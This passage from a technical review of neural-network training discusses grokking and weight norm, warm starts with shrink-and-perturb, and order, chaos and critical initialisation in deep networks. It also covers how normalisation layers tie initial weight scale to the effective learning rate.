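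Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, attributed the delay to weights that are too large. They trained networks while holding the norm of the weights (the square root of the sum of their squares) at a chosen value. Training error was close to zero at any norm above some threshold, but test error was low only in a limited band. A network that starts above the band quickly finds a nearby solution that fits the training data, and after that its gradients almost vanish. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, can then slowly bring it down into the band. If $w_0$ is the starting norm, $w_c$ the norm in the band and $\gamma$ the rate of shrinkage, this takes a time

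$$t \approx \frac{1}{\gamma}\ln\frac{w_0}{w_c}.$$

Halving the norm takes about 69,000 steps if each step removes 0.001% and about 690 steps if each removes 0.1%.

In one experiment, a student network with three tanh layers learned from 100 examples labelled by a random teacher. When its initial weights were half the standard scale, the student generalised quickly at every setting of weight decay. When they were twice the standard scale, it failed to generalise within 100,000 steps without weight decay, generalised late with a little, and generalised sooner with more. Weight decay did not change how soon the student fitted the training examples.

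Large initial weights also produced delays on more ordinary tasks:

- A three-layer ReLU network learned 1,000 MNIST digits from nine times the standard scale. It fitted them quickly, and test accuracy improved much later.
- A recurrent network learned to judge 1,000 film reviews from six times the standard scale. It fitted them within about 100 steps but did not begin to generalise until about step 1,000.
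- A network for graphs learned a property of 200 molecules from three times the standard scale. The test loss dropped sharply only after about 10,000 steps.

None of these tasks showed grokking at the standard initial scale. The film review comparison does not isolate the effect of scale, because the network with large initial weights was trained with weight decay and the standard one was not. The molecule runs used no weight decay, so something else must have led the network to generalise. Liu and colleagues also had to use small training sets, since more data shortened or removed the delay before generalisation.

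Grokking appears on modular addition even at the standard initialisation scale. Liu and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer and saw its weight norm rise while it memorised, then drop below the starting value as it generalised. Holding the norm at 0.8 times the standard value almost eliminated the delay before generalisation.

### Why the change is late and sudden

The band of good norms is a description rather than an explanation. In a ReLU network without constant terms, rescaling all the weights leaves every classification unchanged, so any classifier available at a small norm is also available at a large one. Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, explained the delay through lazy training. They start a network at $\alpha\bar\theta$, where $\bar\theta$ is a fixed list of weights and $\alpha$ is large, and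 make the initial output zero. With weight decay $\lambda$, the weights early in training are approximately

$$\theta(t) \approx \alpha e^{-\lambda t}\,\bar\theta.$$

The weights shrink but hardly change direction. While the factor $\alpha e^{-\lambda t}$ is large, tiny changes in direction are enough to fit the data, so the features stay as they were. The factor reaches 1 at $t=\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\alpha$. Lyu and colleagues proved that, for very large $\alpha$, the network still gives the lazy solution slightly before this time, and slightly after it approaches a solution that meets the first-order conditions for fitting the data with the smallest possible weights. The change is quick compared with the training time before it.

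Weight decay greatly shortens the time a classifier with large initial weights takes to enter the rich regime. Moroshko and colleagues found that when training relies on the loss alone, the loss must become extremely small before this happens. With weight decay, the time grows only as the logarithm of the initial scale.

Lyu and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units on 40% of the sums modulo 97. With initial weights at He and colleagues' standard scale, the network fitted the training sums within a million steps, while its test accuracy stayed near chance and took about ten times as many steps to reach 100%. Larger initial weights, up to 100 times the standard scale, delayed generalisation further. By the formula, each tenfold increase in scale adds about 11.5 million steps at their learning rate and weight decay.

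The gap was wider still when they trained a network on 5% of the entries in a 97-by-97 multiplication table and tested it on the rest. With an initial weight scale of 10, the network fitted the training entries in about 10 steps but took about a million to predict the others. Large initial weights therefore make training fast only if speed is measured by the number of steps needed to fit the training data.

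The solution a network reaches late in training can also generalise worse than the early one. Lyu and colleagues built a classification task that suits the lazy solution, and a diagonal linear network reached 100% test accuracy on it early. With further training, accuracy fell to nearly 50%, a drop they call "misgrokking". Petrini and colleagues also found that lazy training does better on some tasks.

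### Grokking without weight decay

*Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) reports networks that grok without weight decay and while their weight norm increases. One example is a two-layer network with 100 hidden units that learns sums modulo 23 by plain gradient descent. Grokking therefore does not require the norm to fall. Kumar and colleagues argue that it depends on a lazy start followed by late feature learning, and that large initial weights are only one way to make the start lazy.

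To separate laziness from weight size, they use an output multiplier, a constant factor $\alpha$ on the network's output. Their main model is

$$f(x) = \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i + \frac{\epsilon}{2}h_i^2\right), \qquad h_i = w_i\cdot x,$$

and the target is the square of a single weighted sum of the inputs. The constant $\epsilon$ controls how well the initial features suit this target. With $D$ inputs, the lazy solution needs about $D^2/(2\epsilon)$ examples, while a network that learns features needs far fewer. Between those two amounts of data, the network first uses its linear features, which raises the test loss, and later turns its weights towards the relevant direction. A larger $\alpha$ lengthens the delay and a small one removes it. Changing $\alpha$ alone also removed grokking on MNIST and in a one-layer transformer, without any change to the initial weights.

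A gradient step changes the output by an amount proportional to $\eta\alpha^2$, so at a fixed learning rate a network with $\alpha=0.1$ would start 100 times more slowly than one with $\alpha=1$. In these comparisons, Kumar and colleagues set $\eta=\eta_0/\alpha^2$, which makes all the networks start at the same speed. With this correction, a small multiplier gives early generalisation without a slow start. A fixed learning rate can account for much of the apparent speed of lazy networks in such experiments.

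In the chain of two weights that start at 0.1, the kernel grows about a hundredfold during training, so a learning rate corrected to match the initial kernel could be far too high by the end. The experiments also use networks with only a few layers, so they do not test the long waits that arise when many layers start with small weights.

### Weight size or step size

Later studies disagree about whether the weight norm causes the delay in generalisation. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found that five networks of the same width generalised when their typical weight had fallen from between 0.1 and 0.4 at the start to about 0.022. The activation function changed how quickly the weights reached this value, but not the value itself. This pattern could still be a side effect of training.

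Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, trained a two-layer network on sums modulo 59 and found the weight norm at which it normally generalises. In new runs, they waited until the network had memorised the training sums, then held its norm at a chosen multiple of that value. The table gives the median number of steps until test accuracy reached 90%.

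| Norm relative to the usual value | Learning rate 0.001 | Learning rate 0.008 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 | 587 |
| 1.00 | 4,077 | 1,256 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 | 8,007 |
| 1.30 | 27,925 | 16,893 |

The network generalised at every norm, so generalisation does not require a particular norm. But the delay before it generalised grew roughly exponentially with the norm. The same happened in an attention network without normalisation layers, but the effect was much weaker in one with them.

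Rescaling only the initial weights had almost no effect in Truong and colleagues' experiment. Their much stronger weight decay could explain why this result differs from Lyu and colleagues'. Truong and colleagues' settings shrink the weights by about 0.1% per step, so the network loses most of its starting norm within a few thousand steps. In Lyu and colleagues' modular addition experiment, the shrinkage per step is 5,000 times smaller, and the initial scale matters for millions of steps.

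Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, argue that the weight norm matters mainly through the effective learning rate, the size of the steps relative to the size of the weights. They trained small transformers on a fifth of the sums modulo 117, and almost all of them fitted the training sums within about 1,000 steps. When they repeatedly restored the norm to its initial value and used a high enough learning rate, the networks generalised quickly and reliably without any fall in the norm. Raising the learning rate could also trigger grokking, even after several hundred thousand steps.

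The effective learning rate cannot explain all of Truong and colleagues' results. In their table, raising the learning rate eightfold shortens the delay by a factor of 1.7 to 3.2, while a norm about 1.5 times larger lengthens it at least 18-fold. Lyle and colleagues also found that high rates were not always enough. After they added normalisation layers, networks with a fixed norm failed to generalise until weight decay on those layers' scale factors made the attention smoother. The relative importance of step size and weight size depends on the architecture.

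Weight decay can help a network grok, but too much can prevent it. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) trained a network with 12,000 weights to add modulo 10. The network grokked in 20% of runs without weight decay, 27% with weight decay of 0.01 and 90% with 0.1. With 1.0 it never grokked, and its average test accuracy was 2%.

### Warm starts

Training can also start from already trained weights, which is called a warm start. A company that receives new data every day, for example, would save time by continuing from yesterday's network. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2020) trained networks on half of a dataset until they converged and then on all of it. They compared these networks with others trained on all the data from a fresh random start. The table shows some of the accuracies on held-out images, in per cent. Adam is an optimiser that adjusts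 the step size for each weight.

| Network and optimiser | Data | Fresh start | Warm start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer residual network, SGD | CIFAR-10 | 56.2 | 51.7 |
| 18-layer residual network, Adam | CIFAR-10 | 78.0 | 74.4 |
| 18-layer residual network, Adam | CIFAR-100 | 41.4 | 35.0 |
| 18-layer residual network, Adam | SVHN | 93.6 | 93.5 |
| Three-layer network, Adam | SVHN | 76.7 | 69.4 |
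| Single-layer linear classifier, SGD | CIFAR-10 | 40.5 | 39.6 |

On CIFAR-10, the residual network fit the training data from either kind of start, and the warm start took much less time when new data arrived in small batches. Even a few epochs of training on the first half of the data reduced the final accuracy.

These accuracies are low for such networks, partly because Ash and Adams used a learning rate of only 0.001 and no data augmentation (random changes to the training images). They therefore tried three learning rates and four batch sizes in every combination across the stages of training. Some warm-started networks then matched the fresh ones, but they took about as long to train, so speed and generalisation did conflict within this set of choices. The final weights of these networks also had little in common with their starting point.

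A simple change removed it. Before each new round of training, Ash and Adams multiply every weight by a factor $s$ below one and add a little random noise:

$$\theta \leftarrow s\,\theta + \text{noise}.$$

This method is called shrink-and-perturb. With $s=0.6$, a residual network that received CIFAR-10 in batches of 1,000 images trained much faster than one retrained from scratch whenever a new batch arrived, and was as accurate. Somewhat smaller values of $s$ gave better accuracy than retraining from scratch and still saved time. A milder trade-off remained, since stronger shrinking generally improved accuracy but lengthened training.

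Shrinking works partly because it makes the network's predictions less confident while keeping what the network has learned. In a ten-layer ReLU network without biases or normalisation, multiplying all the weights by $s=0.6$ reduces the scores to 0.6% of their former size but leaves their order unchanged. The loss on the old examples rises, so their gradients grow. In an ordinary warm start, the new examples have much larger gradients than the old ones, and shrinking reduces this imbalance. Adding noise without shrinking, or shrinking only the last layer, did not close the gap in accuracy.

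Later comparisons mostly support shrink-and-perturb. In *Slow and Steady Wins the Race* (2024), data augmentation alone did not close the gap, and combining it with L2 regularisation and shrink-and-perturb worked best. *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling* (2025) found that L2 regularisation was enough for most small networks but not for VGG-16, where shrink-and-perturb sometimes beat training from scratch. *Warmstarting for Scaling Language Models* (2024) starts language models from smaller trained ones and reports stable signals when $s$ is at most 0.6 and instability above that.

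Warm starts are only indirect evidence about initial scale, because trained weights differ from random ones in direction as well as size. Lyle and colleagues trained convolutional networks on 10%, 50% or 100% of CIFAR-10 for 70 epochs, then on all of it for another 70. When they kept the weight norm from growing and raised the learning rate again for the second stage, final accuracy no longer depended on how much data the first stage had used, even though they had not shrunk the weights between stages. Ash and Adams tried only constant learning rates in their search, so the conflict they found depends partly on the training schedule.

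## Very deep, very wide networks: the case that the conflict is real

Most of the networks in these experiments had only a few layers, whereas Advani and Saxe asked about very deep ones. Xiao, Pennington and Schoenholz give the most direct theoretical answer in *Disentangling Trainability and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2020). They calculated how lazy training in extremely wide networks changes as layers are added. With small initial weights, training time grows exponentially with depth, but a network that finishes training can generalise. With large initial weights, the network can fit any training set in few steps but learns nothing that helps with new inputs. Xiao and colleagues conclude that trainability and generalisation are, "at least in this case, at odds with one another".

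### Order and chaos

The theory describes how two different inputs pass through an untrained network. Each weight has variance $\sigma_w^2/n$, where $n$ is the width of the layer below, and each unit adds a random constant term with variance $\sigma_b^2$. The activation function is tanh or erf, another S-shaped function. In a very wide layer, the randomness of individual units averages out, so the similarity between the two hidden patterns depends only on their similarity one layer earlier.

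If the two patterns are almost identical, each layer multiplies the squared distance between them by

$$\chi_1 = \sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}[\phi'(z)^2],$$

where $\phi'$ is the slope of the activation function and $z$ is a typical weighted sum inside the network. Larger weights usually make $\chi_1$ larger.

When $\chi_1$ is below one, the network is in the ordered phase. At $\chi_1 = 0.9$, only 0.5% of the squared distance remains after 50 layers, and as depth increases further, the patterns for all inputs converge. When $\chi_1$ is above one, the network is in the chaotic phase. At $\chi_1 = 1.1$, a tiny squared distance grows about 117-fold over 50 layers, and eventually two nearly identical inputs produce patterns no more alike than those of unrelated inputs. The boundary at $\chi_1 = 1$ is called critical initialisation, or the edge of chaos. Distances still shrink there, but only as a power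 of the depth. The boundary is at $\sigma_w^2 = 1$ for tanh without constant terms and at $\sigma_w^2 = 2$ for ReLU, which is He and colleagues' rule.

Poole, Lahiri and colleagues identified the two phases in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (2016). Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues then showed in *Deep Information Propagation* (2016) that gradients vanish with depth in the ordered phase and explode in the chaotic one. They concluded that arbitrarily deep networks can train only if they start close enough to the boundary between the phases. On this account, training fails in both phases. Xiao and colleagues revised it to say that ordered networks fail to train, while chaotic ones train but fail to generalise.

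### What depth does to the kernel

In a lazy network the NTK stays constant, so its initial values determine the whole course of training. For $m$ training examples, these values form an $m$-by-$m$ matrix, with one entry for each pairing of examples. In a deep network, the diagonal entries are all close to one number $p$, and the off-diagonal entries are all close to another number $r$.

Gradient descent then learns the average label at a rate proportional to $p+(m-1)r$ and the differences between labels at a rate proportional to $p-r$. The larger of the two rates limits the step size, because longer steps would make training unstable. The number of steps needed to learn the differences is therefore proportional to the ratio of the rates, called the condition number:

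$$\kappa = \frac{p+(m-1)\,r}{p-r}.$$

Each additional layer changes $p$ and $r$ according to

$$p_{l+1} = q + \chi_1\,p_l, \qquad r_{l+1} = q' + \chi'\,r_l.$$

Here $q$ is the mean square of the signals, $q'$ is the mean product of the signals from two different inputs, and $\chi'$ is the counterpart of $\chi_1$ for two different inputs.

In the ordered phase, different inputs produce almost the same signals in the later layers, so $p$ and $r$ approach the same limit, $q/(1-\chi_1)$. Their difference shrinks in proportion to $l\chi_1^l$, which makes $\kappa$ grow. With $\chi_1=0.8$, going from 50 to 100 layers multiplies the training time by about 35,000. The network quickly learns to output the average label, but takes an extremely long time to learn which example has which label.

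In the chaotic phase, $p$ grows as $\chi_1^l$ while $r$ stays finite. The condition number approaches one, its lowest possible value, and the network learns every pattern of labels equally fast. The learning rate has to shrink exponentially with depth to keep training stable, but training still takes few steps.

At the critical point, $p$ is simply $lq$. The two inputs' signals slowly become alike, so $q'$ is close to $q$ and $\chi'$ is about $1-2/l$. Trying $r_l = c\,lq$ in the equation gives $c = 1-2c$, so $r$ is a third of $p$ and

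$$\kappa \to \frac{m+2}{2}.$$

For 1,000 examples, the limit is 501 regardless of the number of layers. For a critical ReLU network, $r = p/4$ and the limit is $(m+3)/3$, or about 334 for the same 1,000 examples.

### What the trained network predicts

The same two numbers describe the predictions on new inputs. Suppose half the training labels are $+1$ and half are $-1$. Averaged over random initial weights, the fully trained lazy network's output on a new input $x$ is roughly

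$$\hat y(x) \approx \frac{1}{p-r}\sum_{i=1}^{m} K(x,x_i)\,y_i.$$

If $x$ is equally similar to all the training examples, the positive and negative labels cancel and the output is zero. The prediction therefore depends on how much the similarities differ, relative to $p-r$.

In the chaotic phase the differences in similarity shrink while $p-r$ grows exponentially, so the prediction falls as $l(\chi'/\chi_1)^l$. For example, an erf network with $\sigma_w^2=2$ and no constant terms has $\chi_1\approx1.20$ and $\chi'\approx0.92$, so its average prediction is about 1,000 times smaller with 50 layers than with 20. At the critical point the differences in similarity stay finite and $p-r$ grows in proportion to depth, so doubling the depth halves the prediction. In the ordered phase the rough formula no longer holds, but the full calculation by Xiao and colleagues shows that the numerator and denominator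 shrink together and their ratio approaches a finite limit that still depends on the data.

| | Ordered | Critical | Chaotic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition number | grows as $1/(l\chi_1^l)$ | approaches $(m+2)/2$ | approaches 1 |
| Largest stable learning rate | roughly constant | falls as $1/l$ | falls as $\chi_1^{-l}$ |
| Average prediction on new inputs | stays finite | falls as $1/l$ | falls as $l(\chi'/\chi_1)^l$ |

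A tiny prediction can still have the right sign, so tiny predictions alone don't mean that the network fails. But a real network also has a random initial output. In the chaotic phase, lazy training hardly changes this output on new inputs, which leaves an error like the one in Advani and Saxe's frozen subspace. Subtracting the initial output would remove the random part, but in a very deep network the remaining signal could be too small for ordinary computer arithmetic.

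### A simpler kernel with the same trade-off

Xiao and colleagues illustrate the two phases with the radial-basis kernel,

$$K(x,x') = e^{-\|x-x'\|^2/h},$$

where the bandwidth $h$ sets how far apart two inputs can be and still count as similar. They let $h$ double with every layer to imitate the ordered phase, and let it shrink as $1/l$ to imitate the chaotic one.

Two training examples are enough to show the effect. Suppose the label is $-1$ at $x=0$ and $+1$ at $x=1$, and we use the kernel to predict the label at $x=0.8$.

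| Bandwidth $h$ | Condition number | Prediction at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 2.2 | 0.69 |
| 0.01 | 1.0 | 0.02 |
| 0.001 | 1.0 | $4\times10^{-18}$ |

A large bandwidth gives sensible predictions but slow training, while a tiny one makes training as fast as possible but lets each example affect only its immediate surroundings. Mehta and colleagues' memorising sine networks are an example of the tiny-bandwidth case, because the average similarity of their hidden patterns follows the same formula with $h = 2/\sigma^2$. At $h=1$ the kernel trains fast and also predicts well, so the conflict in this example exists only towards the extremes. Unless the weights are critical, depth makes the conflict worse in a plain network, because each additional layer moves the kernel further towards one extreme or the other.

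### The test on images

Xiao and colleagues tested the theory on finite networks by training convolutional networks with SGD on 1,000 images from CIFAR-10. They trained 400 networks, one for each combination of 20 weight variances and 20 depths. Each network's learning rate was a tenth of the theoretical maximum for that network, which makes the comparison between weight scales fair.

Deep in the chaotic phase, every network classified all its training images correctly, but test accuracy was at chance level, around 10%. In the ordered phase, training accuracy fell with depth while generalisation improved. The theory also predicts the depth at which each failure begins, and the experiment matched both predictions. Ordered networks should become untrainable well beyond $-1/\ln\chi_1$ layers, which is about 9 for $\chi_1=0.9$ and 99 for $\chi_1=0.99$. Chaotic networks should stop generalising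 well beyond $-1/\ln(\chi'/\chi_1)$ layers, which is about 4 in the erf example.

Philipp and Carbonell (2018), in *The Nonlinearity Coefficient*, had already found networks that fit their training data but fail on new data, in experiments that did not rely on lazy training. They generated 250 random fully connected architectures for each of three datasets and trained each architecture with 40 learning rates. Before training, they measured how strongly the output responded to small changes in the input, relative to how much it varied over the whole dataset. This coefficient is 1 for a linear function and very large for a chaotic network. The networks with the best test errors had initial coefficients between about 1 and 3. On one dataset they also checked how well the networks could fit the training examples, and several with very large coefficients reached zero or nearly zero training error.

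Those networks were hard to train, however. They generally needed very small learning rates, in one case $4\times10^{-19}$, and Philipp and Carbonell used 64-bit arithmetic so that rounding would not erase such small updates. They think this is why earlier researchers had found such networks untrainable. Chaotic networks therefore train fast only if the learning rate is matched to their enormous gradients.

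### Pooling and dropout

Many image networks use global average pooling, which averages each feature over all positions in the image just before the output. With $d$ positions, pooling divides $p-r$ by $d$ and leaves $r$ unchanged, so the condition number at the critical point approaches $(md+2)/2$. Xiao and colleagues computed exact kernels for as few as 12 images of 6 by 6 pixels. For 12 images, the limit is 7 without pooling and 217 with it, and the computed values agreed with the theory.

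A smaller $p-r$ slows training but makes predictions on new inputs larger. In the chaotic phase, pooling therefore extends the range of depths at which a network generalises. In the ordered phase, it shortens the range of depths at which a network can train, and Xiao and colleagues found a band of depths and weight variances where networks without pooling were much more accurate. This is surprising because pooling usually helps image classifiers. Pooling changes only the depth at which each failure begins and does not remove the trade-off.

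Dropout, which switches off random units during training, at first seems a better remedy because it can stop the condition number from growing exponentially with depth. A single dropout layer just before the output increases $p$ but not $r$, so the two no longer approach the same limit in the ordered phase. If the layer keeps 95% of its units, the condition number for 1,000 examples levels off at 19,000 or more.

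This faster training comes with worse generalisation. In the same formulas, the differences in similarity between inputs still shrink as $l\chi_1^l$, while $p-r$ now stays finite, so the predictions on new inputs fade exponentially with depth, as they do in the chaotic phase. Dropout in every layer is worse for very deep networks. Schoenholz and colleagues showed that it removes the critical point, which limits how deep a trainable network can be.

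### Activation functions that ignore scale

The conflict depends on the activation function. Tanh and erf flatten out for large inputs, so the size of the weights changes the shape of the function the network computes. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying every weight variance by $a$ multiplies every entry of the kernel at depth $l$ by the same factor, $a^l$. The condition number and the average prediction therefore stay the same, and only the learning rate has to change.

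Large weights can still harm a lazy ReLU network of this kind through its initial output, but one can subtract that output. According to the kernel theory, training with the squared error takes no fewer steps with large weights than with small ones. The trade-off Xiao and colleagues found between small and large weights therefore does not apply to these networks, although the predictions of very deep ones still fade as $1/l$.

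### Critical networks that learn features

The theory covers only lazy training. Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau (2019), in *Mean-field Behaviour of Neural Tangent Kernel for Deep Neural Networks*, compared lazy training with ordinary training on handwritten digits. They computed the lazy solution directly from the kernel for 10,000 images, and trained real networks of the same depth by SGD. The table gives their percentage test accuracies for fully connected tanh networks.

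| Layers | Lazy, critical | Lazy, ordered | SGD, critical | SGD, ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95.3 | 96.3 | 97.2 | 97.0 |
| 30 | 97.3 | chance | 97.9 | chance |
| 300 | chance | chance | 98.5 | chance |

The ordered networks are an extreme case. Their weight variance of 0.01 shrinks squared distances by a factor of at least 100 per layer, or $10^{60}$ over 30 layers, so their failure is weak evidence about mildly ordered networks. The last row, with 300 layers and critical weights, is more informative. There, the lazy solution was no better than guessing, while the network trained by SGD was more accurate than any of the shallower ones. A critical ReLU network with 300 layers reached 98.1%, and a convolutional one 99.4%.

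In *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs*, Xiao, Bahri and colleagues (2018) trained convolutional networks with 10,000 layers from critical orthogonal weights, without skip connections or normalisation. The later theory suggests that critical networks with thousands of layers still generalise because a decay of $1/l$ is slow on the scale of real networks. It also explains why the test accuracy of these convolutional networks fell towards that of fully connected ones as they became deeper. Without pooling, the two kinds of network have almost the same kernel at large depth, so the advantage of convolution disappears.

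The results of Hayou and colleagues suggest instead that the good generalisation comes from changes in the kernel during training. If the lazy solution already fails at 300 layers, the kernel of a network that succeeds at that depth must have changed. Their comparison isn't conclusive, because fading predictions should still put the classes in the right order, and rounding errors may have contributed to the chance-level accuracy. Either way, a plain network with hundreds of layers can both train and generalise if its initial weights are critical. The conflict is much weaker at the critical point than on either side of it, where it is severe.

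### When depth is comparable to width

The kernel theory lets the width go to infinity before the depth. Real networks have a finite ratio of depth to width, and Seleznova and Kutyniok (2022) showed in *Neural Tangent Kernel Beyond the Infinite-Width Limit* that this ratio matters. They studied fully connected ReLU networks whose depth $L$ and width $M$ grow together, with $\lambda = L/M$. The networks' biases start at zero but change during training, so the weight scale does affect the kernel.

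They measured how much the kernel varies from one random start to another, using the mean of $K(x,x)^2$ divided by the square of the mean of $K(x,x)$. This ratio is 1 if every start gives the same kernel. In the chaotic phase it approaches

$$\frac{e^{5\lambda}}{2\lambda}\left(1-\frac{1-e^{-4\lambda}}{4\lambda}\right),$$

which is 1.4 for $\lambda=0.1$, 6.9 for $\lambda=0.5$ and 56 for $\lambda=1$. For layers 100 units wide, these values correspond to 10, 50 and 100 layers. At the critical point the ratio also grows exponentially, but more slowly. In the ordered phase it approaches 1.

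The kernel's relative change during the first step of gradient descent also depends on the phase. In the limit, it is infinite in the chaotic phase and zero in the ordered phase. Earlier work found that at the critical point the change grows exponentially with $\lambda$. Lazy training of such deep networks is therefore possible only in the ordered phase.

The proof that chaotic networks cannot generalise assumes a constant kernel, which they have only if they are much wider than they are deep. It does not cover networks whose depth is comparable to their width, although the CIFAR-10 experiment shows that real chaotic networks can fail in the predicted way. The claim that ordered networks train slowly has firmer support, because the kernel is most predictable in those networks.

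A changing kernel can also help. Seleznova and Kutyniok trained networks with 20 layers of 300 units on handwritten digits, starting from ordered, critical and slightly chaotic weights. During training, the kernel values for two images of the same digit grew relative to those for images of different digits. They tentatively suggest that a larger gap goes with better performance.

### Finding the critical point in real networks

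In narrow networks, the standard rule for critical weights is not quite right. *Optimal Initialization in Depth* (Kogler, Schwarz and Kittle, 2026) proves this result for leaky ReLU networks, whose units pass on a small fraction of negative inputs instead of setting them to zero. After $L$ layers, the typical signal has changed by a factor of about $e^{\lambda_1 L}$, where $\lambda_1$ is called the Lyapunov exponent. Under He and colleagues' rule, the typical signal shrinks although its mean square does not, as in the chains of single weights described earlier. If the units pass on a tenth of their negative inputs, the exponent under this rule is −0.085 for layers of 16 units, −0.010 for 128 and −0.001 for 1,024. Over 100 layers, the typical signal falls to about 0.02%, 37% and 90% of its original size, respectively.

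Kogler and colleagues propose slightly larger weights that make the exponent exactly zero. They tested these on handwritten digits, using networks with 100 layers of 10 units each and 100 random starts per method. The new weights clearly beat the standard ones, mainly because more of the networks trained at all. Networks that trained usually reached 85% to 90% accuracy. The correction is negligible for wide layers, so it matters mostly for unusually narrow networks.

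*Criticality versus uniformity in deep neural networks* (2023) describes critical initial weights as necessary but not sufficient for the best trainability. In *Toward a Physics of Deep Learning and Brains*, Ghavasieh, Vila-Miñana and colleagues (2026) found that tanh networks with 300 layers of 300 units trained very differently from different critical starting points. After ten epochs on handwritten digits, training accuracy was high only when the weight variance $\sigma_w^2$ was near 1 and the constant terms were very small. When the variance of the constant terms, $\sigma_b^2$, was about 0.006, no weight variance gave high training accuracy, even though a critical one exists there.

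They explain this by how sharply signal strength responds to a change in the weight variance. The weight variance at which this response peaked predicted where successful training began, with correlations of 98% on the digits and 99% on CIFAR-10. When they left out the constant terms, increasing the width from 200 to 600 units widened the range of weight variances at which the networks trained successfully.

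Ten epochs may have been too few to show that the other networks can't be trained. Hayou and colleagues used a larger $\sigma_b^2$ of 0.04 for their 300-layer tanh network, which reached 98.5% test accuracy after about 150 epochs with a tuned learning rate. The choice of critical point may therefore have more effect on how soon a deep network learns than on whether it can learn.

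## Normalisation and residual connections: how architecture changes the trade-off

Nearly all standard deep networks have normalisation layers and residual connections, which the networks in the preceding calculations lack. Normalisation layers rescale the signals inside the network to a standard size, and with them, large initial weights slow training instead of speeding it up. Residual connections add a layer's input to its output, so the trainable weights can start close to zero without starting close to a saddle point.

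### Layers that ignore the size of their weights

For each unit, batch normalisation subtracts the mean of the unit's weighted sums over a batch and divides by their standard deviation. It then multiplies the result by a trainable gain and adds a trainable offset. Multiplying all the unit's weights by $c$ also multiplies the sums, their mean and their standard deviation by $c$, so $c$ cancels. Layer normalisation does the same across all the units of a layer for a single example, so $c$ cancels only if it multiplies the whole weight matrix.

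In symbols, $f(cw)=f(w)$ for any positive $c$. Taking the slope of both sides with respect to $w$ gives

$$c\,\nabla f(cw) = \nabla f(w), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \nabla f(cw)=\frac{1}{c}\nabla f(w).$$

When the weights are $c$ times larger, a gradient step is therefore $c$ times shorter. Relative to the weights it is $c^2$ times shorter, and only the direction of the weights affects the output. From this, van Laarhoven (2017), in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, concluded that the real speed of learning is the effective learning rate,

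$$\eta_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\eta}{\|w\|^2}.$$

Take a unit with two weights and the output $w_1/\|w\|$, which training has to raise. Weights of $(3, 4)$ give an output of 0.6 and a gradient of $(0.128, -0.096)$, so one step with a learning rate of 1 raises the output to 0.625. Doubling the weights to $(6, 8)$ leaves the output at 0.6 but halves the gradient. A step with the same learning rate then raises the output only to 0.606, about a quarter of the earlier increase. A learning rate of 4 would raise it to 0.625.

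Weights that start ten times larger therefore make SGD a hundred times slower in a normalised layer. Adam divides each gradient by its recent typical size, which reduces the slowdown to a factor of ten. Newton's method, which also uses second derivatives, would avoid the slowdown entirely but requires too much computation for large networks.

Very small initial weights can cause the same problem after a single step. Changing the length of the weights does not change the output, so the gradient is perpendicular to them and every step makes them longer. In the example, weights of $(0.003, 0.004)$ have a gradient of length 160, and one step with a learning rate of 1 gives them a length of about 160. Their effective learning rate is then about a thousand times lower than for $(3, 4)$.

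All these effects concern training speed. If every trainable weight belongs to a normalised layer, multiplying the initial weights by $c$ and the learning rate by $c^2$ leaves the network's outputs unchanged at every step of SGD, provided any weight decay is divided by $c^2$. With these adjustments, the initial scale does not affect generalisation.

### A trade-off in learning rate and weight decay

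In a normalised layer, weight decay raises the effective learning rate. It doesn't limit how complicated a function the network can compute, as it usually does, because shrinking the weights leaves the function unchanged. Noisy gradients lengthen the weights and weight decay shortens them. With learning rate $\eta$ and decay strength $\lambda$, the two effects balance at a length proportional to $(\eta/\lambda)^{1/4}$, which makes the effective learning rate proportional to $\sqrt{\eta\lambda}$. van Laarhoven tested the theory with a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and found that the best learning rate for SGD was inversely proportional to $\lambda$, as predicted.

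Li, Lyu and Arora (2020), in *Reconciling Modern Deep Learning with Traditional Optimization Analyses*, worked out how long the initial weights matter. If the gradient noise has a roughly constant variance $\sigma^2$, measured at weights of length one, then after $t$ steps

$$\left(\frac{\|w_t\|^2}{\eta}\right)^2 \approx e^{-4\eta\lambda t}\left(\frac{\|w_0\|^2}{\eta}\right)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{2\eta\lambda}\left(1-e^{-4\eta\lambda t}\right).$$

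The starting length appears only in the first term, which fades exponentially. Weights that start ten times too long need about $\ln(10)/(\eta\lambda)$ steps to recover. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0005, that is 46,000 steps, or 118 epochs on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128. The usual momentum makes the recovery about ten times faster. Li and colleagues made the initial weights of a residual network a thousand times larger or smaller than standard, and the network trained well within a normal budget only if the learning rate started high.

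They also conjecture that the network's predictions settle into an equilibrium after a number of steps proportional to $1/(\eta\lambda)$, and that only the product $\eta\lambda$ determines this equilibrium. In one test, they trained a residual network on CIFAR-10 under five different schedules for 500 epochs and then gave all five runs the same settings. After a final reduction of the learning rate, all five reached about 95% test accuracy.

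These experiments do show a conflict between speed and generalisation, but it involves $\eta\lambda$ rather than the initial weights. With a smaller $\eta\lambda$, test accuracy was higher after the final learning-rate reduction, but training took longer to reach equilibrium. Starting with a large learning rate and lowering it later shortens that time.

### The parameters that still have a scale

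The last layer normally has no normalisation after it, so the size of its weights still matters. So do the gains and offsets of the normalisation layers. Li and colleagues had to fix all of these at their initial values to make their networks fully scale-invariant.

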